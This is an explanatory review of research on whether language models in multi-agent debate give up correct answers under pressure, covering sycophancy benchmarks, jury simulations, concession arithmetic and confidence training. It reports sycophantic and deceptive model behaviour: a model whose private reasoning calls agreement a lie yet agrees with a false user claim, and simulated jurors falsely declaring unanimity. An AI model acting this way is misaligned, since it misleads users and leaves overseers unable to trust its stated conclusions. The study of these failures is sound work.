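| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

Seeing its own answer gave GPT-4o almost no protection against opposing advice. It kept that answer nearly every time the adviser's answer was blank, but abandoned it in most cases when the adviser disagreed. The larger Gemma model overweighted opposing advice more than the smaller one, so size alone did not fix the problem. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a fictitious adviser with a stated accuracy is much simpler than a real opponent.

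### Newer models and persistent users

UNESCO and University College London published a test of newer models in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate science questions, first with simple disagreement and later with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some questions, and some endorsed claims such as "carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change". Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

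Most answers seem to have stayed the same, but about eight in ten of those that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If each reversal turned a right answer into a wrong one, disagreement alone lowered these models' accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points. A user who merely doubts an answer has supplied almost no evidence about the climate, so these reversals closely fit the definition of capitulation.

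Models that hold their position after one objection may still give it up after many. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who never gives up a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Each conversation opened with a question that took the belief for granted. After each reply, the simulated user wrote a new one-sentence objection, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement. The conversation ended after 25 turns or when the model being tested collapsed, meaning it asserted the false belief in its own voice as a general truth. Hedged concessions did not count as collapse.

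The table shows the percentage of 100 factual questions on which each model had collapsed by a given turn. These figures include the few questions that the model did not answer correctly at first. The last column covers a second set of 100 questions, whose premise was a stereotype instead of a false fact.

| Model | Wrong from the start | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
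|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 62 |

These rates are high for such a strict definition of collapse. They also show that a model's tendency to stick to an answer it can see has limits, because all four models had the whole conversation in context, including their own correct replies.

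Both models gave up correct answers more slowly as the pressure continued. Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 12% of its remaining correct answers per turn up to turn 5, then 8% per turn up to turn 10 and 2.5% after that. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 6 or 7% per turn for the first ten turns and about 3% afterwards. The most likely reason is that the models gave up their weakly held answers first.

All four models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training, since developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend a correct fact against someone who keeps disputing it. If they are right, developers can train models to resist pressure, which supports the case for training debaters against opponents. However, the stereotype figures somewhat overstate the models' resistance. One model avoided endorsing a stereotype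 about Vietnamese people but advised a traveller to behave as if it were true, and this did not count as a collapse.

The opponent's skill mattered too. On the factual questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns 50% of the time against the full simulated user, but only 20% of the time against a fixed script that did not depend on its replies. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, the collapse rate by turn 25 dropped from 92% to 75%. A debate between strong models is closer to the test with the full simulated user, since each debater can adapt its objections to what the other has just written.

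The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, 22% of plain disagreements and 20% of fallacious logical arguments, so better reasoning does not seem to have made the pressure effective. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. If the difference is real, debaters arguing over a calculation would face the less effective kinds of pressure.

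Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models tested, which could bias its own score. A human annotator who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdicts on 88 of them. Any one figure could therefore be off, but hardly by enough to explain rates of 65% and above. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than the four tested and may do better.

### Conceding without being persuaded

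In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It still held this position firmly at turn 9 but gave it up at turn 12, after a plain challenge. In its private reasoning at turn 12, the model described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

When a model collapsed, its reasoning often still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5, read the reasoning behind each collapse where it was available. On factual questions, the correct position appeared in 83% of these cases for DeepSeek and Gemini and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, it appeared in 65% to 87% of cases, depending on the model.

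Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user. The results make it unlikely that the models had forgotten the answer or been argued out of it in most of these cases. They are weaker evidence of a motive, because a model can mention a correct fact in its reasoning and then give more weight to the user's insistence. Shapira and colleagues favour this explanation for sycophancy in general. The traffic-light case is harder to explain that way, because the reasoning described the reply as a lie.

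In a debate, the mismatch between a model's reasoning and its reply matters more than the cause. Debaters normally see only each other's replies, so the other models would treat DeepSeek's concession as a sincere change of mind and might count it as evidence. A developer who can see the reasoning could catch many such concessions by checking whether the reasoning still supports the old answer, but this check would miss about half of Claude Sonnet 5's collapses on factual questions.

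### Juries that deadlock

The strongest evidence of stubbornness comes from a simulation of *12 Angry Men*, the 1957 film in which one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve copies of a model the personalities of the film's jurors and had them discuss the case, with a vote every twelve turns. The discussion ended when they were unanimous or when nobody had changed a vote for three rounds. Ersoz ran nine juries of GPT-4o and nine of Llama 4 Scout, and of these 18 juries, 17 deadlocked and one acquitted.

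GPT-4o's juries averaged about one changed vote per discussion. An instruction to weigh all the evidence and not cling to first instincts made no difference to them, but it raised Llama's average from two changes to six. Ersoz proposes that heavier training on human feedback makes GPT-4o more rigid. This is hard to reconcile with the latitude experiment, where GPT-4o dropped a visible answer 84% of the time.

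A better explanation is that the jurors were playing parts, and a model that stays in character changes its mind only if the character would. The instructions described one juror as absolutely certain of the boy's guilt and the lone dissenter as unshakeable. They also gave each juror a manner of speaking and, in most cases, arguments to make. Two of the three versions of the experiment also assigned the starting votes. The third did not, but it kept the personalities, and the GPT-4o jurors still hardly changed their votes.

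The comparison can't prove this, because the two experiments differ in other ways. The latitude questions came with an adviser of known accuracy, while the jurors weighed doubts about a murder case with no answer to look up. Ersoz also ran each version only three times per model, on a single case. But the results show that a model known for yielding can hold a position through dozens of turns, and that the dissenter can do so against a large majority.

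Some of the Llama jurors responded to the deadlock by announcing that the jury was unanimous when it was not, and writing a closing scene. A program that took the jury's decision from the transcript instead of polling each juror would have recorded a false consensus.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) also describes model jurors as hard to sway, based on a much larger simulation called JuryBench. It covers 500 invented criminal cases, 12 juror profiles and 20 models, with 432,000 decisions in total. Each juror decided a case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. For most models, the verdict was the same in 70 to 80% of the pairs. Wu compares this with research suggesting that most human jurors make up their minds early in a trial.

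But the models appear to have reached the two verdicts separately. If so, the juror had no earlier verdict to keep or abandon when it read the statement, and the result measures only how much one more piece of evidence changes a verdict. A plea from someone who wants to be acquitted perhaps should not change it much. With GPT-5.4, the statement left 83% of verdicts unchanged, and the rest split almost evenly between harsher and more lenient. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was harsher with the statement than without it. So the models did not simply side with whoever had spoken to them, which is some evidence against indiscriminate deference, but weak evidence that they would keep a verdict they had already given.

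### Debaters that expect to win

Competition can instead make models more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. Since only one side can win, the average estimate should be 50%, but it was 73% after the opening speeches, 78% after the rebuttals and 83% at the end. In 62% of the debates, both models' final estimates were at least 75%.

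The models were overconfident even against equally strong opponents. When they debated copies of themselves, their average confidence in winning rose from 64% to 75%. When the prompt told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50% to 57%. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

These figures measure how confident each model was of winning, not whether it believed its side of the debate. A lawyer can expect to win a case without believing the client, and a model could be 83% sure of winning while privately preferring the other side. The figures therefore don't contradict the experiments in which models give in. The rise in confidence may even have the same cause as the attachment to visible answers, because each model gave its estimate just after writing a speech, with all its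 own earlier speeches in view and before reading the opponent's latest one.

Overconfidence of this kind makes a debater less likely to concede, even when conceding is justified. It would undermine any protocol that relied on a debater to withdraw when it was losing, or that let the judge weigh the debaters' stated confidence. The models in these debates date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may have changed.

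### When models yield and when they dig in

Four conditions account for much of the difference between these results: whether a model can see its own answer, how confident it is, whether it has been assigned a role, and how long the pressure lasts. Debate designers set at least three of these, often unintentionally.

Multi-agent debate usually leaves a model's previous answer in view, which gives many models some protection against giving way too easily. Starting a new conversation each round, or listing all the answers without attribution, probably removes that protection, since Gemma defended an answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. Labelling each answer with the model that gave it is easy, but it protects mistakes as well as correct answers and did little for GPT-4o.

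Confidence is harder to control. If the sharp thresholds in the latitude experiment carry over to debate, a model will keep the answers it is almost certain of and give up many that it thinks are only probable. Developers have little need for debate about the answers it is almost certain of, so capitulation would be most common on the questions where debate might otherwise help.

Assigning each debater a side seems to be the strongest protection against capitulation, and judge-mediated debate usually does this. But a debater assigned the wrong side will be as hard to move as one assigned the right side, so the judge has to work out which side is right. The evidence that assigned sides reduce capitulation is also indirect. A better experiment would give one model the same questions and opponent, with and without an assigned side.

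Prolonged pressure wears down even models that resist at first, so limiting the number of rounds should help, but it can't prevent models from giving way early. Most debates last two to five rounds, and within five turns the four models in Tang and colleagues' test had already given way on between a quarter and a half of the factual questions.

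## Whether models that change their answer move towards the truth

Frequent yielding doesn't ruin a debate if the debaters who yield are mostly the ones who are wrong. Tang and colleagues' test measured how often models gave up correct positions, but models might give up wrong ones even more often. Whether discussion helps depends on how the two rates compare.

### Who concedes matters more than how often

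A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes this precise. An honest debater argues for the right answer before a judge, and a dishonest one argues for a wrong answer. The honest debater concedes with probability h and the dishonest one with probability d, independently of each other. If only one concedes, the judge accepts the other's answer. If neither concedes, the judge is right with probability q, and if both do, the judge guesses. The chance of a right verdict is then

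accuracy = (1 − h)(1 − d)q + (1 − h)d + hd/2

With a judge who is right 75% of the time when nobody concedes, the formula gives these results:

| Honest debater concedes | Dishonest debater concedes | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| never | never | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% | 81% |
| 30% | 10% | 56% |

In the second and third rows, the debaters concede equally often on average, but accuracy differs by 19 percentage points. In the last row, they concede less often than in either of those rows, and accuracy is the lowest.

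If both debaters concede at the same rate c, the formula reduces to 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(1 − c)², so conceding always moves the judge's accuracy towards 50%. When concessions are rare, they improve accuracy only if d/h, the dishonest debater's concession rate divided by the honest debater's, is greater than q/(1 − q). If the judge is right 75% of the time, the dishonest debater must concede more than three times as often as the honest one. If the judge is right 90% of the time, it must concede more than nine times as often. A good judge would have rejected most wrong answers anyway, so the dishonest debater's concessions add little, while the honest debater's concessions mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones.

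Similar arithmetic applies to a group without a judge. Suppose a share p of the answers are right, and in the next round the models abandon a fraction v of the right answers and correct a fraction r of the wrong ones. Then

new share of right answers = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)r

Discussion improves accuracy only if r/v is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at the start, r is the rate at which models correct wrong answers, and v is the rate at which they abandon right ones. If 75% of answers are right at the start, r must be more than three times v. Discussion is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy where the models were already doing well.

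### What discussion does to accuracy

Wynn and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten groups of three. They compared each group's majority vote before discussion to its vote after two rounds of discussion, using questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. In the worst case, a group of one Llama and two Mistral models dropped from 40% to 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In the best case, a group with one model of each kind rose from 58% to 63% on the same benchmark.

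Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but more answers switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group had given it. Models that had kept a right answer in the first round were less likely to do so in the second.

These comparisons can't show that the other models caused the losses, because a model may change its answer whenever someone asks it to try again. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) added two controls. Ten copies of a small model had three rounds to answer each question. In the debate condition, each copy read the others' reasoning between rounds. In the self-correction control, it saw only its own previous answer and a similar request to revise. In the other control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone affects the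 answers. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote in per cent, then the rates at which individual copies abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones during debate.

| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
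| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes). In five of the six rows, models did better when given reasoning about an unrelated problem than when given other copies' reasoning about the problem they were solving. This is a poor result for debate, although the unrelated solutions may have helped because they contained useful steps.

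The 70% figure for Ministral needs caution. The researchers limited each reply to 350 tokens on the arithmetic problems. When they tried the same limit on the exam questions, 82% of Ministral's replies in debate were unusable because the model ran out of room before giving a readable answer. They raised the limit for the exam questions but not for arithmetic, so cut-off replies could account for many of the right answers that Ministral appeared to abandon there.

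Qwen's arithmetic results are more puzzling. Its copies corrected wrong answers almost three times as often as they abandoned right ones, and the average copy was right 56% of the time after debate, compared with 54% after self-correction. Yet the vote was less accurate after debate, at 59% compared with 61%. On average, 84% of the copies agreed on the most common answer after debate, compared with 73% after self-correction, so the vote had fewer independent mistakes to cancel out.

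Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern with five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies had disagreed, they were right an average of 42% of the time after reconsidering alone and 46% after reading each other's answers and reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' work corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

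### Following numbers and following reasons

If good arguments win, the switches that depend on reading an argument should go towards the truth more often than the rest. Hao and colleagues' data allow a test, because they recorded the direction of each change as well as what prompted it:

| What prompted the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
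| A request to reconsider | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The bottom row is the only one where more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by a difference of 20. Arguments did not noticeably move these models towards the truth, whereas simply thinking again did. The table doesn't show that arguments mislead, though, because the difference could easily be chance and many easy corrections had already happened in the rows above.

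A model can only adopt a right answer from its peers if at least one of them has it. Among the models that were wrong and had kept their answer when asked to reconsider, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong models that had a peer with the right answer with models that were already right, adjusting for how many peers supported each model's first answer. They found that GPT-4o's yielding only mildly favoured right answers. When models saw only the others' answers, those that were wrong switched to a right answer 33% of the time, and those that were right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time.

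The number of peers giving an answer had a much larger effect. In a further experiment, the researchers used the answer key to control how many of a model's four peers were right. The model gave the right answer 6% of the time when none of them was, only 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports the same dependence on numbers in a panel of seven models acting as judges, where 96% of the verdicts that changed after one round of debate moved towards the majority among the other six. A majority is often right, so these changes may be towards the truth, but they add little to a vote taken before the debate.

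Models also respond to reasons, including bad ones. Hao and colleagues showed each model a wrong answer from one peer and varied what accompanied it. They used questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64 | 20 | 23 |
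| The answer and an assertion that it was correct | 65 | 24 | 38 |
| The answer and general remarks that solved nothing | 78 | 12 | 36 |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong solution | 87 | 37 | 54 |

GPT-4o gave in more often when the answer came with empty remarks, while DeepSeek gave in less often, so at least one of the newer models seems able to discount them. A plausible wrong solution still made all three models give in most often. Because the questions were unusually hard for GPT-4o, the percentages overstate how often ordinary debate misleads it. A wrong solution was also longer than a bare answer, which may explain part of its effect.

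### Telling models to stand firm

Wynn and colleagues tried telling debaters that accuracy matters more than agreement, but the models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The researchers told each model that it would receive a fixed payoff for every correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They took the idea from surveys in which small payments for correct answers made people's factual beliefs less partisan.

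People who slant their answers to support their party may already know the truth, so paying them for correct answers gives them a reason to state it. Telling a model that correct answers are rewarded doesn't help if it doesn't know which solution is correct. The reward was also only a sentence in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what training with real rewards would do.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied the debaters' personalities instead. They measured how often debates that began with at least one right answer failed to end in agreement on it. On common-sense questions, the failure rate was 86% for pairs of Llama 3.3 70B models and 82% for pairs of Qwen3-32B models. It would have been 50% if the right and wrong debaters had been equally likely to win each other over. However, the measure also counts debates that were still undecided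 after five rounds, so not all of these failures were capitulations.

To find out why debaters abandoned right answers, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score how much each debater merely echoed the others. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the rate of abandoning right answers. Part of this correlation was inevitable, because the scoring instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that had changed to match someone else's. The correlation therefore overstates the evidence that debaters switched just to agree with the others.

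Yao and colleagues then wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who values harmony above accuracy, and tested every combination. On common-sense questions, two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. They scored 83.6% without these prompts, so the best of 45 combinations gained about a quarter of a point, which could easily be luck. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama model scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without the prompts.

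The researchers recommend mixing agreeable debaters ("peacemakers") with combative ones ("troublemakers"), since many of the best combinations were mixed. But on common-sense questions, the pair made up of two different models did best when both were troublemakers. The results support avoiding all-peacemaker panels much more clearly than they support any particular mixture.

In the concession model, prompts like these raise or lower h and d together. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well from the pattern of first answers which models would switch to a peer's answer, but not whether a switch would help. They gave an instruction encouraging independence to the 20% of models most likely to switch. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but useful switches also fell, by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably change.

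When the researchers used the answer key to pick only models that started with a right answer, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 15 points in the group at highest risk. Encouraging independence therefore works very well when the developer already knows which models are right, but in that case a debate is unnecessary.

### Letting confident answers count for more

Selective yielding requires some signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. In the tally model of debate that Choi and colleagues proposed, expected belief in the right answer stays level because every answer counts equally. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed this by having each debater attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. In their version of the tally model, an answer counts in proportion to its score:

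new tally for k = old tally for k + total confidence of the debaters who answered k

In the earlier example, five debaters each started with a 60% belief in the right answer. Suppose right answers carry a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. After one round, a debater's belief in the right answer rises to 62.6% on average. If these scores are swapped, it falls to 57.4%. Zhu and colleagues prove the general result that expected belief in the right answer rises as long as more confident answers are more likely to be right.

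Ordinary models barely meet this condition. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic debates, the copies of Qwen stated an average confidence of 98% but were right 56% of the time, and those with right answers were only 2.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones. With that gap, the debaters in the example would move only from 60% to 60.2%. Debate narrowed the gap, which was 3.4 points when the copies corrected themselves alone. Ministral's copies were also 98% confident after debate, but only 14% of them were right.

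Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models to report confidence accurately. Apart from scaling, the reward for a confidence of w is

log(w) if the answer is right, and log(1 − w) if it is wrong

A model that claims 90% confidence loses 0.11 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong. On average, it does best by stating its true chance of being right. The researchers also rewarded correct answers given after reading the other debaters' answers and confidence scores, so that the models would learn to use the scores as well as produce them.

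They also changed the first round. Instead of taking five first answers at random, they generated ten and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. This helps because debaters can adopt a right answer only if one of them has proposed it, but it doesn't change whether they tend to move towards the right answer during the debate. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

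The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes lifted debate slightly above the vote. However, the vote appears to come from untrained models, and training to answer correctly could improve a model with or without confidence scores. A fairer comparison is with models trained to combine answers but not rewarded for accurate confidence. With varied first answers, Qwen scored 74.0% and Llama 70.0% under this training, so confidence added about two points for one model and one point for the other.

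Picking first answers for variety gives rare answers more weight than they had in the original ten. Rare answers are often wrong, so variety is worth having only if the debaters can then recognise the right answer. The proof that variety helps relies on an unproven assumption that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. In ordinary debates, the correlation between variety and the improvement from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, which is very weak support for that assumption.

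### Consulting others only when unsure

The probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer can be a better guide to whether the answer is right than the confidence it states. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked at these probabilities in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. On competition mathematics, answers were right 86% of the time when every word had a probability of at least 99%, and 51% of the time when the least certain word had a probability below 50%.

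In their method, a leader answers first, and the process ends there if the leader is confident. Otherwise, one peer challenges the answer, the leader revises it, and further peers join one at a time only if the leader is still unsure. A confident leader therefore never receives an objection it could capitulate to. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, this method answered 87.2% of problems correctly, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for ordinary debate. It used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and a tenth as many as the debate.

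Under their assumptions, consulting others raises accuracy by at least

share of questions where the leader is unsure × chance that a peer is right × improvement from seeing a right answer

If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer has the right answer on half of those, and seeing it makes the leader 20 percentage points more accurate, the overall gain is at least 3 points. But the proof also depends on the leader losing no accuracy, on average, when none of its peers is right. A leader that yields easily would break this assumption, and unsure leaders are the most likely to yield. The method also doesn't correct confident mistakes, and about 14% of the very confident answers in the test were wrong.

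### Training models to criticise before they update

Confidence scores tell a debater whom to trust, but a debater that can find the error in a solution needs to trust no one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this ability to the tally model. Besides counting the others' answers, a debater examines them and adds m further points to its tallies according to its own critique. If A is the sum of its old tallies, n the number of answers it reads and p its belief in the right answer, then

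expected new belief = p + advantage / (A + m + n)

where the advantage is the number of points the critique gives to the right answer, on average, minus mp, the number it would give if it merely repeated the debater's existing belief. Belief rises if the advantage is positive and falls if it is negative.

Suppose a debater with tallies of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one reads five answers and a critique that adds 1.6 points to the right answer and 0.4 to the wrong one. The critique adds 2 points in total and the debater's current belief in the right answer is 0.6, so the advantage is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The tallies now total 17, and belief in the right answer rises by 0.4/17, or 2.4 percentage points. With the same advantage, the next two rounds add 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points, because each new critique is a smaller share of the growing tallies. The debaters' answers also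 become more alike, which weakens the final vote. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the vote's error, five voters whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent voters. A few rounds of debate should therefore help more than many.

To make the advantage positive, the researchers had a model solve a mathematics problem eight times, then showed it two of its solutions, one labelled as its previous answer and the other as another agent's. The version that worked best used solutions with the two most common answers, in random order. The prompt asked the model to list the points of conflict, check the disputed steps, and then either switch or defend its answer. The model earned a reward of +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, whether or not it had switched.

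They compared this with ordinary training on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, for a vote among five copies and for one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote | Ordinary training, debate | Self-debate training, vote | Self-debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
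| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

After ordinary training, debate hardly improved on the vote. After self-debate training, debate gained between 1.7 and 4.9 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. The extra computation doesn't explain this, because a 4B model that received less training in total still did better in debate than the one with ordinary training.

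After self-debate training, 2.2% of answers in debates among the 4B models changed from right to wrong, down from 3.3%, and 9.4% changed from wrong to right, up from 5.3%. This is the clearest evidence that training can make models yield selectively. By contrast, the rivalry in Kenton and colleagues' experiment seems to have made the critic less willing to concede, regardless of whether the generator was right.

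The models improved less at explaining their choices. When another model graded their critiques, the average score for correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. They may have learned to recognise the better solution without learning to explain reliably what was wrong with the other, which would make them less useful to a judge who has to follow the argument.

Voting can also beat debate when it uses more answers. With up to 32 answers per problem, a vote among copies of the 8B model with self-debate training reached 65.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the debate, in which five copies answered twice. Longer debates didn't close the gap on most problem sets, since accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts.

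Self-debate training also needs an answer key, so developers would have to train on subjects like mathematics and hope that the skill carries over to others. Liu and colleagues tested this with questions about common sense, everyday situations, medicine and which of two replies people would prefer. After ordinary training, debate was 1.2 points less accurate than the vote. After self-debate training, it was 0.2 to 0.5 points more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks, the training removed most of the harm that debate did but left almost no reason to prefer debate to a vote.

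## Whether like-minded models push one another to extremes

If every model on a panel already leans the same way, none has to give in, but discussion can still change the group's position. Psychologists have found that people in like-minded groups often end up with a stronger version of the view they started with, an effect called group polarization.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated the effect in 1969. They asked French students to rate their opinions privately, discuss them until the group agreed, and then rate them privately again. The students began with a fairly good opinion of President de Gaulle and a fairly poor one of Americans, and both opinions became more extreme.

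Here, "polarization" means that a single group moves in a single direction, whereas in politics it usually means that a population splits into opposing camps. A group can agree without polarizing. Suppose four people rate a proposal 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. If they all settle on 1.5, they have agreed, but the group's average has not changed. If they all settle on 2.5, they have also polarized. Polarization differs from an information cascade too, because a group can polarize even when everyone explains everything they know.

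### Why honest sharing can make everyone more extreme

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that arguments cause the shift. People lean towards a position because they know more or better arguments for it, so when like-minded people talk, most of the arguments they hear support the same side.

Suppose three people start with even odds on a claim. Each argument for it doubles the odds and each argument against it halves them. All three know the same argument against, and each also knows two arguments in favour that the others haven't heard. Each person's odds are therefore 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, so each is 67% sure. After they share their arguments, each knows six for the claim and one against, which raises the odds to 32 to 1 and makes all three 97% sure.

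Nobody exaggerated or deferred to anyone. If they had only shared their confidence and averaged it, they would have stayed at 67%. The new figure is justified if the arguments are independent evidence, but it is much too high if all six came from the same newspaper article.

Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, tested this idea in a simulation. Their agents were simple programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. There were three possible arguments for a claim and three equally strong ones against it, and whether the claim was true partly determined which were available in a given run. Each agent drew some of the evidence, formed a belief and then exchanged arguments with others. Over 800 runs, the average belief usually moved further in the direction the group already leaned. When all the agents could communicate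 with one another, the shift was sharper in larger groups because the available arguments were shared sooner.

These agents had no wish to fit in, so group polarization doesn't require irrationality. Polarization may even improve accuracy, because strong evidence for a true claim is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. On factual questions, the arguments should therefore lean towards the truth on average. But this assumes that the arguments reflect the world. A model's arguments also reflect what people wrote and what developers rewarded in training, and these may lean away from the truth.

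### Comparison and repetition

The main rival explanation is social comparison. People want others' approval, and when they discover that the group shares their view, they may adopt a stronger version of it to stand out or to feel that they belong. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments are enough to explain it. A 1986 meta-analysis by Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute but arguments tend to have the larger effect.

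The two theories make different predictions for an evenly split group. Comparison within each camp should drive the camps apart, while an exchange of arguments should bring them together, since each side hears points it didn't know. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein tested this with 455 students. The two camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

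People can also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Those who repeatedly expressed their opinion became more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused one another's arguments.

### Groups that polarize and groups that don't

In *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed over 500 mock juries and decided on punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment. When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts.

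When the juries had to name a sum of money, however, their awards were systematically higher than the median juror had favoured beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Unlike in ordinary polarization, the direction of the shift depends on which arguments are easier to make, not on the group's initial lean. A panel of models that must agree on a number, such as the probability of an accident, could have the same problem if alarming arguments are more persuasive than reassuring ones.

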